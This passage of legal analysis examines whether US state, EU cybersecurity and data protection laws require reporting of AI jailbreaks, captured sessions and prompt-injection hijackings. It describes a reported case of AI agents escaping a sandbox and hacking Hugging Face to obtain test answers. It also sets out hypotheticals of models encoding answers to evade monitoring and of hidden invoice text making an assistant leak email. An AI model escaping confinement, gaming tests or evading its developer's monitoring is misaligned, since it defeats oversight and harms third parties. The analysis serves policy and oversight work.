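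The category for catastrophic harm doesn't apply either, because there has been no harm. If the user built the weapon and seriously injured 60 people, the developer would have to report it. If the weapon injured 20 people, the developer probably wouldn't have to report under this category unless the attack also caused more than $1 billion in damage.

The deadline runs from when the developer learns of the incident, which may be long after the session. Suppose the session took place on March 1, the attack followed on June 1, and the police told the developer on June 10 that the two were connected. The developer would have until June 25 to report to California, and until about June 13 to report to New York and Illinois once their laws are in force. By either deadline, other users could have been exploiting the same jailbreak for more than three months.

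Cyberattacks are harder to fit into the definition, because they count only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. Suppose the user had spent the hour directing the model through an attack on a payment network, approving each step, and the attack caused $2 billion in damage. The developer could argue that the user supervised the attack, so the harm falls outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk. That argument would be much weaker if the user had given a captured agent a target and left it to run unattended. How long a jailbreak lasts could therefore matter legally, because an agent that stays captured for hours needs less supervision than one the user has to jailbreak again at every step.

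All three laws have a reporting category for loss of control, but none defines the term. In one sense, the developer lost control of its model for an hour, but "loss of control" more naturally suggests a model that nobody is directing, and this model did what its user wanted. The definition doesn't matter in the original case because nobody was hurt, but it would if the user had poisoned one person. If a successful jailbreak counts as loss of control, that single injury is enough to require a report. Otherwise, the developer probably has no duty to report until the harm reaches the much higher catastrophic threshold.

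An injection case fits this category better. Suppose hidden text in a document takes over a hospital's AI agent, which then changes a patient's prescription and makes the patient ill. The user and developer no longer control the model, although an outsider is directing it. Most people would probably call that loss of control, and one injury would be enough to qualify.

State officials will have to interpret the term, probably in California first. Singer, Bateman and colleagues argue in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere. That seems especially likely in New York and Illinois, which use the same definition.

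The deception category is the only one that doesn't require harm. It probably doesn't apply to the original case, because the user, rather than the model, used deception to get past the developer's safeguards. But if the user told the captured model to encode its answers so that the developer's classifiers wouldn't recognise them, the model would be using a deceptive technique to get around its developer's monitoring. The laws don't explicitly require the idea to be the model's own, so the category might still apply when the model is following a user's instruction.

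The developer would still have to decide whether this demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. An hour of expert-level help with a chemical weapon, hidden from the developer's monitoring, is much stronger evidence than one coded answer, so persistence could again affect the legal result, although the definition doesn't mention it. A developer that wanted to avoid reporting could argue that the risk hadn't increased, because it had always known that some jailbreaks would succeed.

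Read literally, the 24-hour rule also would not require a developer to warn anyone before an attack. The rule applies when "a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk" of death or serious injury. If the developer reads the records and finds that the user plans to release the chemical tomorrow, no critical safety incident has happened yet. A court might read the California law more broadly, since the legislature instructed courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes. The developer can still call the police, and other laws might require it to.

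### The Hugging Face breach

A real incident in July 2026 tested the same definitions. On July 16, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its agents were responsible. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability with its usual cyber classifiers turned off and had confined them to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. The agents used a previously unknown software flaw to get online, then hacked Hugging Face to obtain the answers to the test.

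Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, concluded that OpenAI might not have had to report the incident. Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited, so only the deception category could apply, and they were unsure about every part of that category.

It was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. They got around its restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers, but they may have just been using every means available. The public accounts did not show whether they tried to hide what they did. The exception for evaluations probably did not apply, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking ability, not to provoke an attack on a real company.

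Arnold and Llerena thought the requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk would be the hardest to meet, because the breach was so far from causing mass injury or a billion dollars in damage. But there is a reasonable argument that the breach met it, because the definition of catastrophic risk specifically includes models that carry out cyberattacks without human oversight or evade their developer's control, and these agents did both. The breach may qualify if "demonstrates" means giving evidence that a model can and will behave in these ways, but probably doesn't if it means coming close to a catastrophe. A cautious developer would have good reason to report a similar event, but one that stayed silent would have a serious defence.

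The hour-long session is a weaker case for reporting than the breach because a user was telling the model what to do and the model did not attack an outside company. If lawyers can reasonably doubt that the Hugging Face breach was reportable, an ordinary captured session seems unlikely to be, unless the model also helped hide what was happening. A captured session is also easier to keep quiet, since the developer may be the only party besides the user that ever finds out. Hugging Face, by contrast, detected the break-in and announced it before OpenAI did.

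A broader criticism of the deception category is that a developer often can't tell whether a model deceived it, or whether the event shows greater risk, without investigating first. A report is partly meant to start that investigation, yet the law requires one only when the answers already point to a serious problem. Arnold and Llerena, who make this criticism, therefore argue for wider triggers.

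After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI itself called for a stronger law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants SB 53 to require monitoring models during training and evaluation for conduct that could defeat another company's security and compromise its confidential information. This would address events like the breach, but not the hour-long session, which took place on a public service.

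### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU AI Act covers more models and more kinds of harm than the American laws. According to Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, its safety requirements apply to companies that trained a model deployed in the EU using at least 10²⁵ computing operations, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. That threshold is a tenth of the American one, and the Act sets no minimum revenue for these duties.

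Article 55 requires these developers to evaluate their models, including with adversarial tests, to assess and reduce serious risks, and to protect the models against cyberattacks. They must also track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

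- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Act doesn't set a deadline in days for these reports, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that explains how to comply with the Act, does. Its Safety and Security chapter gives signatories 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

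OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the chapter. Meta has not, so it must show the European Commission that it complies in some other adequate way. According to Kodama and Chen, companies that do not sign can also expect more requests for information, because the AI Office will know less about how they meet their obligations.

The original hour-long session probably isn't a serious incident in the EU either, because it hasn't led to any of the listed harms. But the results differ once the facts change. The table assumes that all the laws are in force and that the developer has signed the Code.

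| What happened | State laws | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| The user gets an hour of prohibited answers and nobody is hurt | Probably no report | Probably no incident report |
| The model writes those answers in code to avoid monitoring | Possible report | Probably no incident report |
| The user's weapon kills one person | Report only if a jailbreak counts as loss of control | Report within 10 days |
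| The user's weapon seriously injures 60 people | Report | Report within 15 days |
| The user directs an attack that seriously disrupts a power grid | Probably no report if the user supervised each step | Report within 2 days |
| A hijacked agent sends a user's private email to an outsider | Probably no report | Possible report within 5 or 15 days |

The phrase "directly or indirectly" accounts for several of these differences. The EU Act can require a developer to file a report even when its model led to harm only through a person's actions. The Act also sets no minimum number of victims.

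It is harder to judge whether the stolen email must be reported. Privacy and data protection are fundamental rights in the EU, so an injection that exposes someone's correspondence could involve an infringement of obligations that protect those rights. A serious break-in through the agent might also count as a cybersecurity breach. It is unclear how much data an attacker would have to take before the AI Office considered either one serious. Cybersecurity and data protection laws, including the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, have separate reporting duties that may fit this case better.

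The Hugging Face breach would also be easier to report under the Code, because breaking into a company's systems looks much like a serious cybersecurity breach and nobody has to decide whether the model was deceptive. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model may be an obstacle, because it excludes models that a company uses only for research and development before putting them on the market. That exclusion might cover the unreleased model, but OpenAI would find it harder to rely on for GPT-5.6 Sol.

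European reports also require much more detail than American ones. Signatories must explain the root cause and the chain of events, describe any relevant patterns found while monitoring the model, and list the corrective measures they have taken or recommend. They must send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. For session capture, the chain of events would include both the jailbreak and the requests that followed it, so a developer that had kept only the first prohibited answer would have trouble explaining it.

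Signatories must also tell deployers and users how to report incidents. This could help a developer learn about a captured session that only the deployer noticed, but it does not require the developer to warn deployers or users.

Signatories have been expected to follow the Code since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce these rules a year later. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The largest penalty for a single violation of the state laws is $3 million.

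### Duties that do not depend on an incident

A developer may have to disclose something about session capture even without a reportable incident, for example because of its own published commitments. California requires each large frontier developer to publish and follow a safety framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risks, tests its safeguards and responds to critical safety incidents. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. New York has a similar rule that calls for more detail.

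A framework's promise to notify the government whenever a jailbreak defeated the safeguards against chemical weapons would be binding. The hour-long session could then require a report even though it falls outside the definition of an incident. But developers write their own frameworks, and a company that can be fined for breaking a promise has a reason to promise less. It can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic's commitment to tell the US government about significant jailbreaks would be easier to enforce under these provisions if it were in the company's framework than if it appeared only in an announcement.

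From January 1, 2028, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to publish a framework and hire an independent auditor every year. The developer must give the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, then publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. An auditor could discover that a developer had failed to reassess a model after a serious jailbreak as its framework promised, but would have little to check if the framework contained no such promise.

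Developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the extent to which outside testers were involved. These reports can reveal some jailbreaks before or at launch, but they are much less useful for a jailbreak that someone discovers a month later. If the developer responds by training a new classifier without changing the model, it could reasonably argue that it hasn't substantially modified the model and doesn't need to publish a new report.

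All three state laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. A developer that says nothing about a jailbreak hasn't made a statement, so the ban doesn't create a general duty to disclose. But it may limit what the developer can keep saying. Suppose a developer announced in January that its safeguards reliably prevent users from getting help with chemical weapons, then discovered the hour-long session in March. The January statement is protected if it was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time, but repeating it in April would be much riskier.

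The ban could also apply to a statement that is literally true. A developer might say it has "fixed" a jailbreak after blocking only the reported prompt, knowing that other prompts can still capture a session for just as long. If the jailbreak involved weapons advice, a regulator could argue that the statement was misleading about a catastrophic risk. A similar statement about an office assistant that leaks email would probably fall outside the ban because the risk isn't catastrophic.

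The EU's model report is probably the most promising way to get the hour-long session reported to a regulator. Under the Code, a developer gives the AI Office a report on each covered model, explaining why it considers the model's risks acceptable. The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this justification. The Code's examples of such events include near misses as well as serious incidents, so the developer may have to tell the AI Office before anyone is hurt.

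Whether the hour-long session requires an update depends on what the developer said before. If it told the AI Office that the risk of chemical weapons advice was acceptable because its safeguards would limit users to isolated fragments, an hour of detailed answers would seriously undermine that claim. If it had already assumed that a few skilled attackers would succeed and relied on monitoring to catch them, one session caught the next day might change very little. A developer that counted only the first successful answer before launch, without measuring whether jailbreaks persisted, might not know whether its original justification still held.

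The state laws have a narrower version of this duty. Large developers must send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. If a hidden instruction took over one of the developer's own coding agents, and the developer assessed this as a catastrophic risk, a summary should include that assessment. The summaries would not cover the takeover of a customer's session, because that is not internal use.

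Finally, California and Illinois protect frontier developers' employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer can't punish them for telling the state Attorney General or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, but nobody needs to have been hurt. Someone on the safety team who believed the company was ignoring a dangerous form of session capture could therefore report it with legal protection. These provisions do not protect outside researchers in a private bounty programme, who may have found the same flaw but signed an agreement not to discuss it.

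## When cybersecurity and data protection laws require a report

The duty to report under the AI laws mostly depends on how much harm a model has caused. Cybersecurity and data protection laws focus more on whether someone has broken into a system or obtained data they had no right to see, which can happen long before anyone is hurt, so they can cover some captured sessions that the AI laws leave out. The most important of them for developers is probably the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, because it can require a report about a flaw as well as an attack.

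### The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting rule

The Act, formally *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. Most of it applies from December 11, 2027, but the reporting duties began on September 11, 2026. These duties fall on the manufacturer, meaning the company that markets a product under its own name, even if another company built it.

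Manufacturers must report two kinds of event. The first is an actively exploited vulnerability, meaning a flaw that reliable evidence shows a malicious actor has exploited in a system without the owner's permission. The second is a severe incident affecting the product's security, such as an attacker inserting malicious code into the channel that delivers the manufacturer's updates.

The manufacturer files its report on an online platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The report goes to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), usually in the country where the manufacturer makes most of its cybersecurity decisions. ENISA normally receives it simultaneously, and the CSIRT forwards it to the CSIRTs in other EU countries where the product is available. According to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*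 (2026), a manufacturer that picks the wrong country's CSIRT may have to file again.

For an actively exploited vulnerability, the manufacturer owes three reports:

- An early warning, within 24 hours of becoming aware of the exploitation. It can be very short, but should list the EU countries where the manufacturer knows the product is available.
- A fuller notification, within 72 hours of becoming aware. It describes in general terms the product, the flaw and how the attacker exploited it, along with what the manufacturer has done and what users can do.
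- A final report, within 14 days after a fix or other mitigation becomes available. It covers the flaw's severity and impact, the details of the fix, and anything the manufacturer knows about the attacker.

Severe incidents have the same first two deadlines, but ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives manufacturers a month after the 72-hour notification to file the final report.

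The manufacturer becomes "aware" when an initial assessment gives it a reasonable degree of certainty, according to *Ready, respond, report*, Mondaq's summary of European Commission guidance. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the information can come from anywhere, including a customer complaint or a news story. The record of a session may be enough to make a developer reasonably certain that someone used a jailbreak, even if the developer hasn't reproduced it.

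The developer also can't delay the final report until it has a perfect fix. A new classifier that blocks most attempts is a mitigation, so the report is due within 14 days of the classifier's release. If the developer has no mitigation, the 14-day period doesn't start, but the CSIRT can ask for updates in the meantime.

The first two reports may be due while a flaw is still under embargo. The CSIRT can delay forwarding a report in exceptional circumstances, including during a coordinated disclosure, to limit the risk of a leak. The rule therefore requires manufacturers to tell some officials about the flaw but doesn't end the embargo. Filing a report also doesn't by itself increase the manufacturer's liability, which should slightly reduce the incentive to avoid written records.

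A manufacturer that fails to report faces a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €500 million, a little less than under the EU AI Act.

### Which chatbots count as products

The Act applies to a "product with digital elements", which means hardware or software that can connect to a device or network. On July 27, 2026, the European Commission published guidance on the boundary between products and online services. As Addleshaw Goddard summarises it, an app installed on a phone is a product, while a web application used only through a browser usually isn't. The Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) takes a similar position on standalone software that a provider runs remotely. None of this guidance is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what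 the Act means.

A chatbot that exists only as a website is therefore probably outside the Act. But most large developers also offer a phone or desktop app that can't work without the model on their servers. The Act treats remote processing as part of a product if the manufacturer designed the processing or had someone else design it, and if the product could not perform one of its functions without it. A hosted model that answers questions typed into the developer's own app seems to meet both conditions.

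As a result, two people could use the same jailbreak on the same model, one through the app and the other through the website, and only the first would be using a product that the Act covers. The developer might still have to report an attack through the website, because the duty concerns flaws in its product and the app relies on the same flawed model. The developer could reply that nobody had exploited the flaw in the app. The July guidance gives this reply some support because it requires a report about a flaw in a third-party component only if someone has exploited it in the manufacturer's own product. But a hosted model that the developer built is not a third-party component, so a cautious developer would report the attack.

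The analysis changes when a deployer builds someone else's model into its own app. The European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), a March draft that the July version replaced, gives the example of a banking app with a customer support chat that another company wrote and runs. The draft treats the chat like a third-party component of the bank's app, because the bank only licenses it. It would treat a slightly modified version of a standard service the same way, so this would probably also cover a bank that lightly customised a developer's model.

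If an attacker exploited the chat, the bank would probably have to report it, as the manufacturer of the finished app. The model's developer might have no duty under the Act, even though it understands the flaw much better. The American AI laws instead put the duty on the developer and none on the deployer. Addleshaw Goddard advises manufacturers to require suppliers by contract to tell them about flaws early enough to meet the deadlines. Without such a contract, a bank might know that its chat had misbehaved but not whether a jailbreak was responsible.

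The Act most clearly covers software that people install. The July guidance includes browser extensions, so the Act covers an AI agent that runs as an extension and reads the pages its user visits. These agents are also especially exposed to prompt injection.

### Whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability

The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw in a product that a cyber threat can exploit. "Susceptibility" describes quite well how certain prompts can jailbreak a model. EU law defines a cyber threat broadly, as something that could harm computer systems, their users or other people. On a literal reading, a weakness that lets a criminal use a model to attack a hospital is a vulnerability, even if the model keeps working normally.

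The rest of the Act suggests a narrower reading. Its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that courts use to interpret a law, cite weaknesses in a product's identification and authentication functions as examples of flaws that attackers exploit. The Act's test for severe incidents concerns the confidentiality, integrity, authenticity and availability of data or functions. A chatbot that explains how to make a chemical weapon may not have compromised any of these, and CVSS has the same difficulty with misuse. A developer could argue that the chatbot's answer is a content problem, which other laws cover.

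This dispute largely does not arise in the injection case. If hidden text can make an assistant send its user's files to a stranger, the product fails to keep data confidential, and most security engineers would call that a vulnerability.

Even if jailbreaks count, it is unclear what would count as one vulnerability. The prompt is the means of attack, and the flaw is whatever makes the model respond to it. If a developer defines the flaw as the model's general susceptibility to jailbreaks, attackers are always exploiting it, and a single report would cover every jailbreak for as long as the model exists. If each wording is a separate flaw, the developer could owe a new report every time an attacker changes a few words. Reporting by technique would be sensible, with one report covering all prompts that work the same way. Session capture might then need its own report if the model kept complying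 after the developer blocked the technique that started it.

Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the Commission may publish further guidance on how the Act fits with the AI Act. Until it does, developers have 24 hours to judge for themselves how the two laws fit together.

### Users who capture their own sessions

In the earlier example, a user jailbreaks a public chatbot and spends an hour getting answers about a chemical weapon. If the user did this in the developer's app, the Act applies. Even if a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability, the developer must report only if the user was a malicious actor who exploited it in a system without the system owner's permission.

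The Act requires reliable evidence that the user was malicious. A user who wants to build a weapon is malicious by any ordinary standard, but a list of alarming prompts may not be reliable evidence of that intent, since a novelist or a bored teenager could ask many of the same questions.

Whether the user had permission is harder to judge. The user owns the phone, but the model runs on the developer's servers, so the developer seems to be the relevant system owner. The developer allowed the user to send messages but prohibited jailbreaks in its usage policy. A jailbreak could therefore count as exploiting the system without permission, or as breaking the rules of a system the user had permission to use. The Act does not define "system owner" or explain whether breaking a usage policy is enough to count as acting without permission.

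The recitals support the second view. They describe active exploitation as a malicious actor's use of a product flaw that results in a security breach affecting the manufacturer's users or someone else. In the hour-long session, nobody's account, data or network was breached. The developer therefore probably has no duty to report, although an authority that wanted such reports could plausibly argue otherwise from the definition's wording.

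If the user spent the hour getting help to hack a hospital and then hacked it, the hospital would suffer a security breach. Whether the breach "resulted" from the chatbot's flaw would depend on how much the model contributed. The case that it did would be much stronger if a captured agent broke into the hospital's network itself than if a chatbot explained a technique found in any textbook.

Two variations are easier to decide. A user who downloads an open model and jailbreaks it on their own computer owns the system, so the jailbreak has the owner's permission. If a researcher finds the jailbreak while testing the model in good faith, the recitals say the discovery should not require a report. This depends on the researcher's intentions, not the number of prohibited answers, so a test of persistence would not become active exploitation just because it was long.

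Practical considerations also give reason to doubt that the Act covers ordinary misuse. Developers keep and search records of what people do with their models, so they often have better evidence of misuse than a company whose software runs on its customers' machines. If every malicious jailbreak had to be reported, a large developer might constantly have to send 24-hour warnings. The CSIRTs could do little with most of them, because no other organisation would have a system to repair.

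### An outsider who reads a customer's email

Suppose an accountant at a French company uses an AI assistant installed on a work computer and connected to the company's email. On March 1, 2027, the accountant asks it to summarise an invoice. Hidden text in the invoice bypasses the assistant's safeguards, and for the rest of the afternoon the assistant searches the mailbox and sends messages about employees' salaries to an outsider.

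This case meets each part of the definition fairly easily. The assistant is installed software, and the developer's hosted model is part of the same product. The flaw exposes confidential data. The outsider is malicious, and neither the accountant nor the employer gave anyone permission to read the mailbox. The assistant's log of the searches and messages is reliable evidence of what happened. The developer has to report even though the attack affected only one customer and nobody lost money.

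If the developer becomes reasonably certain of the attack at noon on March 8, it must send the early warning by noon on March 9 and the fuller notification by noon on March 11. If it releases a classifier that blocks the technique on March 15, the final report is due by March 29.

How long the jailbreak lasted doesn't affect whether the developer must report, because reading one email would have been enough. It does affect the final report, which must describe the flaw's impact. An attacker who controlled the assistant all afternoon may have read thousands of emails, compared with perhaps one during a single reply.

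The theft might also be a severe incident, because the Act's test covers any incident capable of weakening a product's ability to protect sensitive data. But the recitals describe severe incidents as ones that affect the manufacturer's own development, production or maintenance. A better example would be hidden text that took over a coding agent inside the developer's company and made it add malicious code to the next update. The developer would have to report this even before any customer had installed the update, since the test includes incidents that could lead to the introduction of malicious code.

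### Other laws that apply to the stolen email

The theft involves personal data, so the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies too. Article 33 puts the main duty on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. Here that is the accountant's employer, which must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. Leaked salary details probably create such a risk.

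If the developer handles the mailbox only on the employer's behalf, it is a processor under the GDPR and must tell the employer about the breach without undue delay. This duty fills part of a gap in the American AI laws, under which a developer that learns an outsider captured a customer's session need not tell the customer. But the duty covers only breaches of personal data. The GDPR would not apply if the assistant had sent the outsider only a machine design, and it normally would not apply to the user's hour of chemical weapon answers.

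NIS2, an EU directive on cybersecurity in important sectors, matters most if the assistant runs only in a browser, because the Cyber Resilience Act would then probably not apply. According to that Act's recitals, NIS2 covers cloud services, including software that a provider runs remotely, if the provider is at least a medium-sized company. This probably includes many AI developers. They would have to send a national authority an early warning of any "significant" incident within 24 hours and a notification within 72 hours.

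For cloud providers, the Commission's detailed rules from 2024 count an incident as significant if a suspected malicious act compromised the confidentiality of data connected with the service, with no minimum number of victims. The developer could therefore also owe a report under NIS2 about one stolen mailbox, although the report would cover the incident rather than the flaw. The accountant's employer would have its own duty only if it worked in a covered sector, such as energy or health, and the theft was serious enough. National laws implementing the directive differ on when the reporting period begins and who receives the report.

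If the accountant worked for a bank, the bank would need to check the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU's rules on technology risks in finance. DORA requires the bank to file a first report within four hours of classifying an incident as "major", and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. In its detailed rules on DORA reporting, the European Commission says that supervisors need this information quickly and that the first report should contain only the most significant facts. An incident affecting one mailbox would often not be major, but one in which an agent leaked thousands of clients' account details might be.

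In the United States, a company with publicly traded shares must report a cybersecurity incident to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) if it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The report is normally due within four business days of the company deciding that the incident is material. The attack on the accountant's mailbox is unlikely to qualify unless the mailbox contained something like merger plans, but the same attack on thousands of customers could. Either the developer or an affected customer might have to file, depending on whose business suffered. The filing is public, so it could alert people who wouldn't receive any of the confidential reports. However, the company can leave out technical details if disclosing them would make the problem harder to fix, so investors may learn very little about how the jailbreak worked.

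A single captured session could require several reports from two companies, with deadlines that start running at different times. The EU is considering a common entry point for such reports. Addleshaw Goddard points out that this would simplify filing but leave the different thresholds and deadlines in place.

### How the triggers compare

The table sets these laws beside the AI laws. It gives the main trigger for each and the deadline for the first report.

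| Law | Who reports | Main trigger | First deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer of the product | Malicious exploitation of a flaw, or a severe security incident | 24 hours after becoming aware | National CSIRT and ENISA |
| NIS2 | Company in a covered sector | Significant incident | 24 hours after becoming aware | National CSIRT or other authority |
| DORA | Financial company | Major technology incident | 4 hours after classifying it, and within 24 hours of becoming aware | Financial supervisor |
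| GDPR | Controller of the data | Personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours after becoming aware | Data protection authority |
| US securities rules | Company with publicly traded shares | Material cybersecurity incident | 4 business days after deciding it is material | SEC and the public |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Office of Emergency Services |
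| New York and Illinois AI laws, from 2027 | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | State authorities |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developer of a highly capable model | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office |

An example shows the difference. Suppose a researcher privately tells the developer about the weakness in its assistant on February 1, 2027, a month before the attack on the accountant. On April 1, another attacker uses the same weakness to take over a hospital's agent. The agent changes a prescription, and a patient dies. The developer learns of the death that day.

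The Cyber Resilience Act requires the first report on March 9, when the known damage is one stolen mailbox. The AI laws mostly require reports only after the death. Under the EU Code of Practice, the developer would have until April 11 to report the death. If the takeover counts as loss of control, New York and Illinois would require a report by April 4 and California by April 16. An authority that relied only on these incident reports would learn of the flaw at least three weeks after the CSIRT, and after a death that an earlier warning might have helped prevent.

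The deception category in the state laws, however, does not require harm, and under the Code the developer might have to update its model report after a near miss. Early warnings under the Cyber Resilience Act go to cybersecurity teams, who may know little about AI models, and the Act covers the misuse case poorly or not at all. The AI laws may be the only ones that require an incident report for a jailbreak that helps people make weapons.

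### Flaws that nobody has exploited

In February, the developer knew about the weakness but had no evidence that anyone had exploited it, so none of the laws in the table would normally have required an incident report. The Cyber Resilience Act treats ordinary software the same way. According to Addleshaw Goddard, a vulnerability does not trigger a report under the Act however serious it is, and according to Mondaq, this includes a previously unknown flaw with no sign of malicious use. A duty to report every serious jailbreak a developer discovers would therefore go further than what the EU requires of companies that make operating systems or firewalls.

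The rule is reasonable because companies find many flaws and fix most of them before anyone uses them, and because a government database of unfixed flaws would attract spies. These reasons are weaker for a jailbreak that the developer can't fully fix, because a warning may only be able to prevent an attack if it comes before the first one.

The rule also gives developers a reason not to look for exploitation. A company that searches its records carefully will find evidence and have to report it, while one that rarely checks may honestly remain unaware. Addleshaw Goddard notes that the reporting duty does not require manufacturers to search their older products for attacks. Customers and researchers can partly correct for this, because a report with good evidence can make the developer aware.

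The Act also lets anyone voluntarily report a flaw to a CSIRT or ENISA, and a company takes on no additional obligations by doing so. This partly addresses the Frontier Model Forum's worry that sharing information about a flaw could trigger new duties. If someone other than the manufacturer reports an actively exploited flaw, the CSIRT must inform the manufacturer without undue delay. A finder whose emails to a developer went unanswered could use this route to make sure the company knew about an attack, and the company would then find it hard to dispute when it found out. ENISA's platform did not accept voluntary reports when it opened in September, but Help Net Security reports that ENISA plans to add them later.

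## What users and businesses could be told

Most reports required by security laws go to authorities and stay confidential, so the accountant whose assistant leaked salary details would not learn of the leak from them. The people affected get a warning only if another duty requires one or a developer chooses to give one. Some vendors publish notices about hijacked assistants, but these can contain too little information to help. In August 2026, Microsoft told Copilot users that they did not need to do anything about a flaw. According to the people who found it, the flaw let an attacker plant instructions that would stay until the user deleted them.

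### Three audiences

Three groups might need a warning: deployers, end users whose session or accounts an outsider may control, and the general public. This leaves aside users who take over their own sessions.

Businesses that deploy a model can use the most detail. A bank that runs a customer service agent can switch off the agent's access to accounts, restrict what it reads and search its own logs, but only if the bank knows which versions have the weakness, how long they have had it and what traces an attack leaves. The bank may also be the only one that can reach its customers, because the developer may know only which company is paying for the model. Developers therefore often rely on deployers to pass warnings on to end users.

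End users need information about their own accounts more than details of the flaw. They would want to know whether someone took over their session, what the assistant opened or sent, and whether anything the attacker planted is still there.

Warning the public is most useful when the same trick works on many products. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported numerous real attempts to plant lasting recommendations in assistants' memory, using links that open an assistant with a prompt already filled in. In Microsoft's example, a button hid an instruction to remember a cloud company as the best choice for business investments. The link formats it listed covered assistants from several companies, so an advisory from any one vendor would have described only part of the problem. Planting a recommendation doesn't require a jailbreak, but a more harmful instruction could get into memory the same way.

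### What the law already requires

Since September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe incident to inform the authorities, the affected users and, where appropriate, all users. Where necessary, it must also explain how users can limit the damage. The Act sets no deadline in hours for telling users, but the national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) can tell them itself if the manufacturer is too slow. For a severe incident, the CSIRT can also inform the public or order the manufacturer to do so.

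In the accountant's case, the developer would have to warn the customer that hidden text could take over the assistant and explain how to remove anything the attack left behind. If the developer could not tell which other customers had opened similar documents, it would have trouble justifying a warning to this customer alone. But the Act does not require the developer to list the emails the assistant read. If a user jailbreaks a chatbot to get weapons advice, the developer probably does not have to notify users or report the jailbreak to the authorities.

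From December 11, 2027, manufacturers will also have to publish information about flaws they have fixed, including unexploited flaws, which the duty to report to authorities doesn't cover. They must describe the flaw, its impact and its severity, identify the affected product, and help users fix the problem. The duty to publish begins when a "security update" is available, and a developer that only adds a classifier on its own servers might argue that it has not issued one. The Act also lets manufacturers delay publication until users have had a chance to install the patch, which is a poor reason for delay when users have nothing to install.

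Two more of the 2027 rules could help. A product's instructions will have to mention known or foreseeable circumstances that may lead to significant cybersecurity risks. For an assistant that reads and sends email, those circumstances should include hidden instructions. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component will have to tell the component's maker. If a bank's licensed chat counts as a component of its app, the bank would have to report any flaw it finds in the chat to the developer. The American AI laws do not require this.

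The GDPR protects the people whose data leaked, who may not be the people whose session was captured. Article 34, set out in GDPR.eu's *Communication of a personal data breach to the data subject*, requires the controller to tell them without undue delay if the breach is likely to put their rights and freedoms at high risk. The notice must include at least a contact point, the likely consequences, and the measures the controller has taken or proposes, according to *What shall the communication of the personal data breach* from UODO, Poland's data protection authority.

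The accountant's employer might therefore have to notify every employee whose salary leaked. It would have no duty to other companies that use the same assistant. With a consumer assistant, the developer would probably be the controller and would have to notify the user directly. According to the text published by activeMind.legal, if contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort, the controller must inform them in an equally effective way, such as a public announcement. The controller can skip the notice if it has since taken measures that mean the high risk is no longer likely to materialise. Blocking the original attack might not meet that condition if a planted instruction is still in the assistant's memory.

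The authority can also order a controller to notify people, but only if it knows about the breach. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that EU governments want to require reports to authorities only for high-risk breaches, the same threshold as for notifying people. A company that wrongly judged a breach to be minor would then tell neither the authority nor the people affected. The change is not yet law, and as of November 24, negotiations were waiting for the European Parliament to adopt its position, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026).

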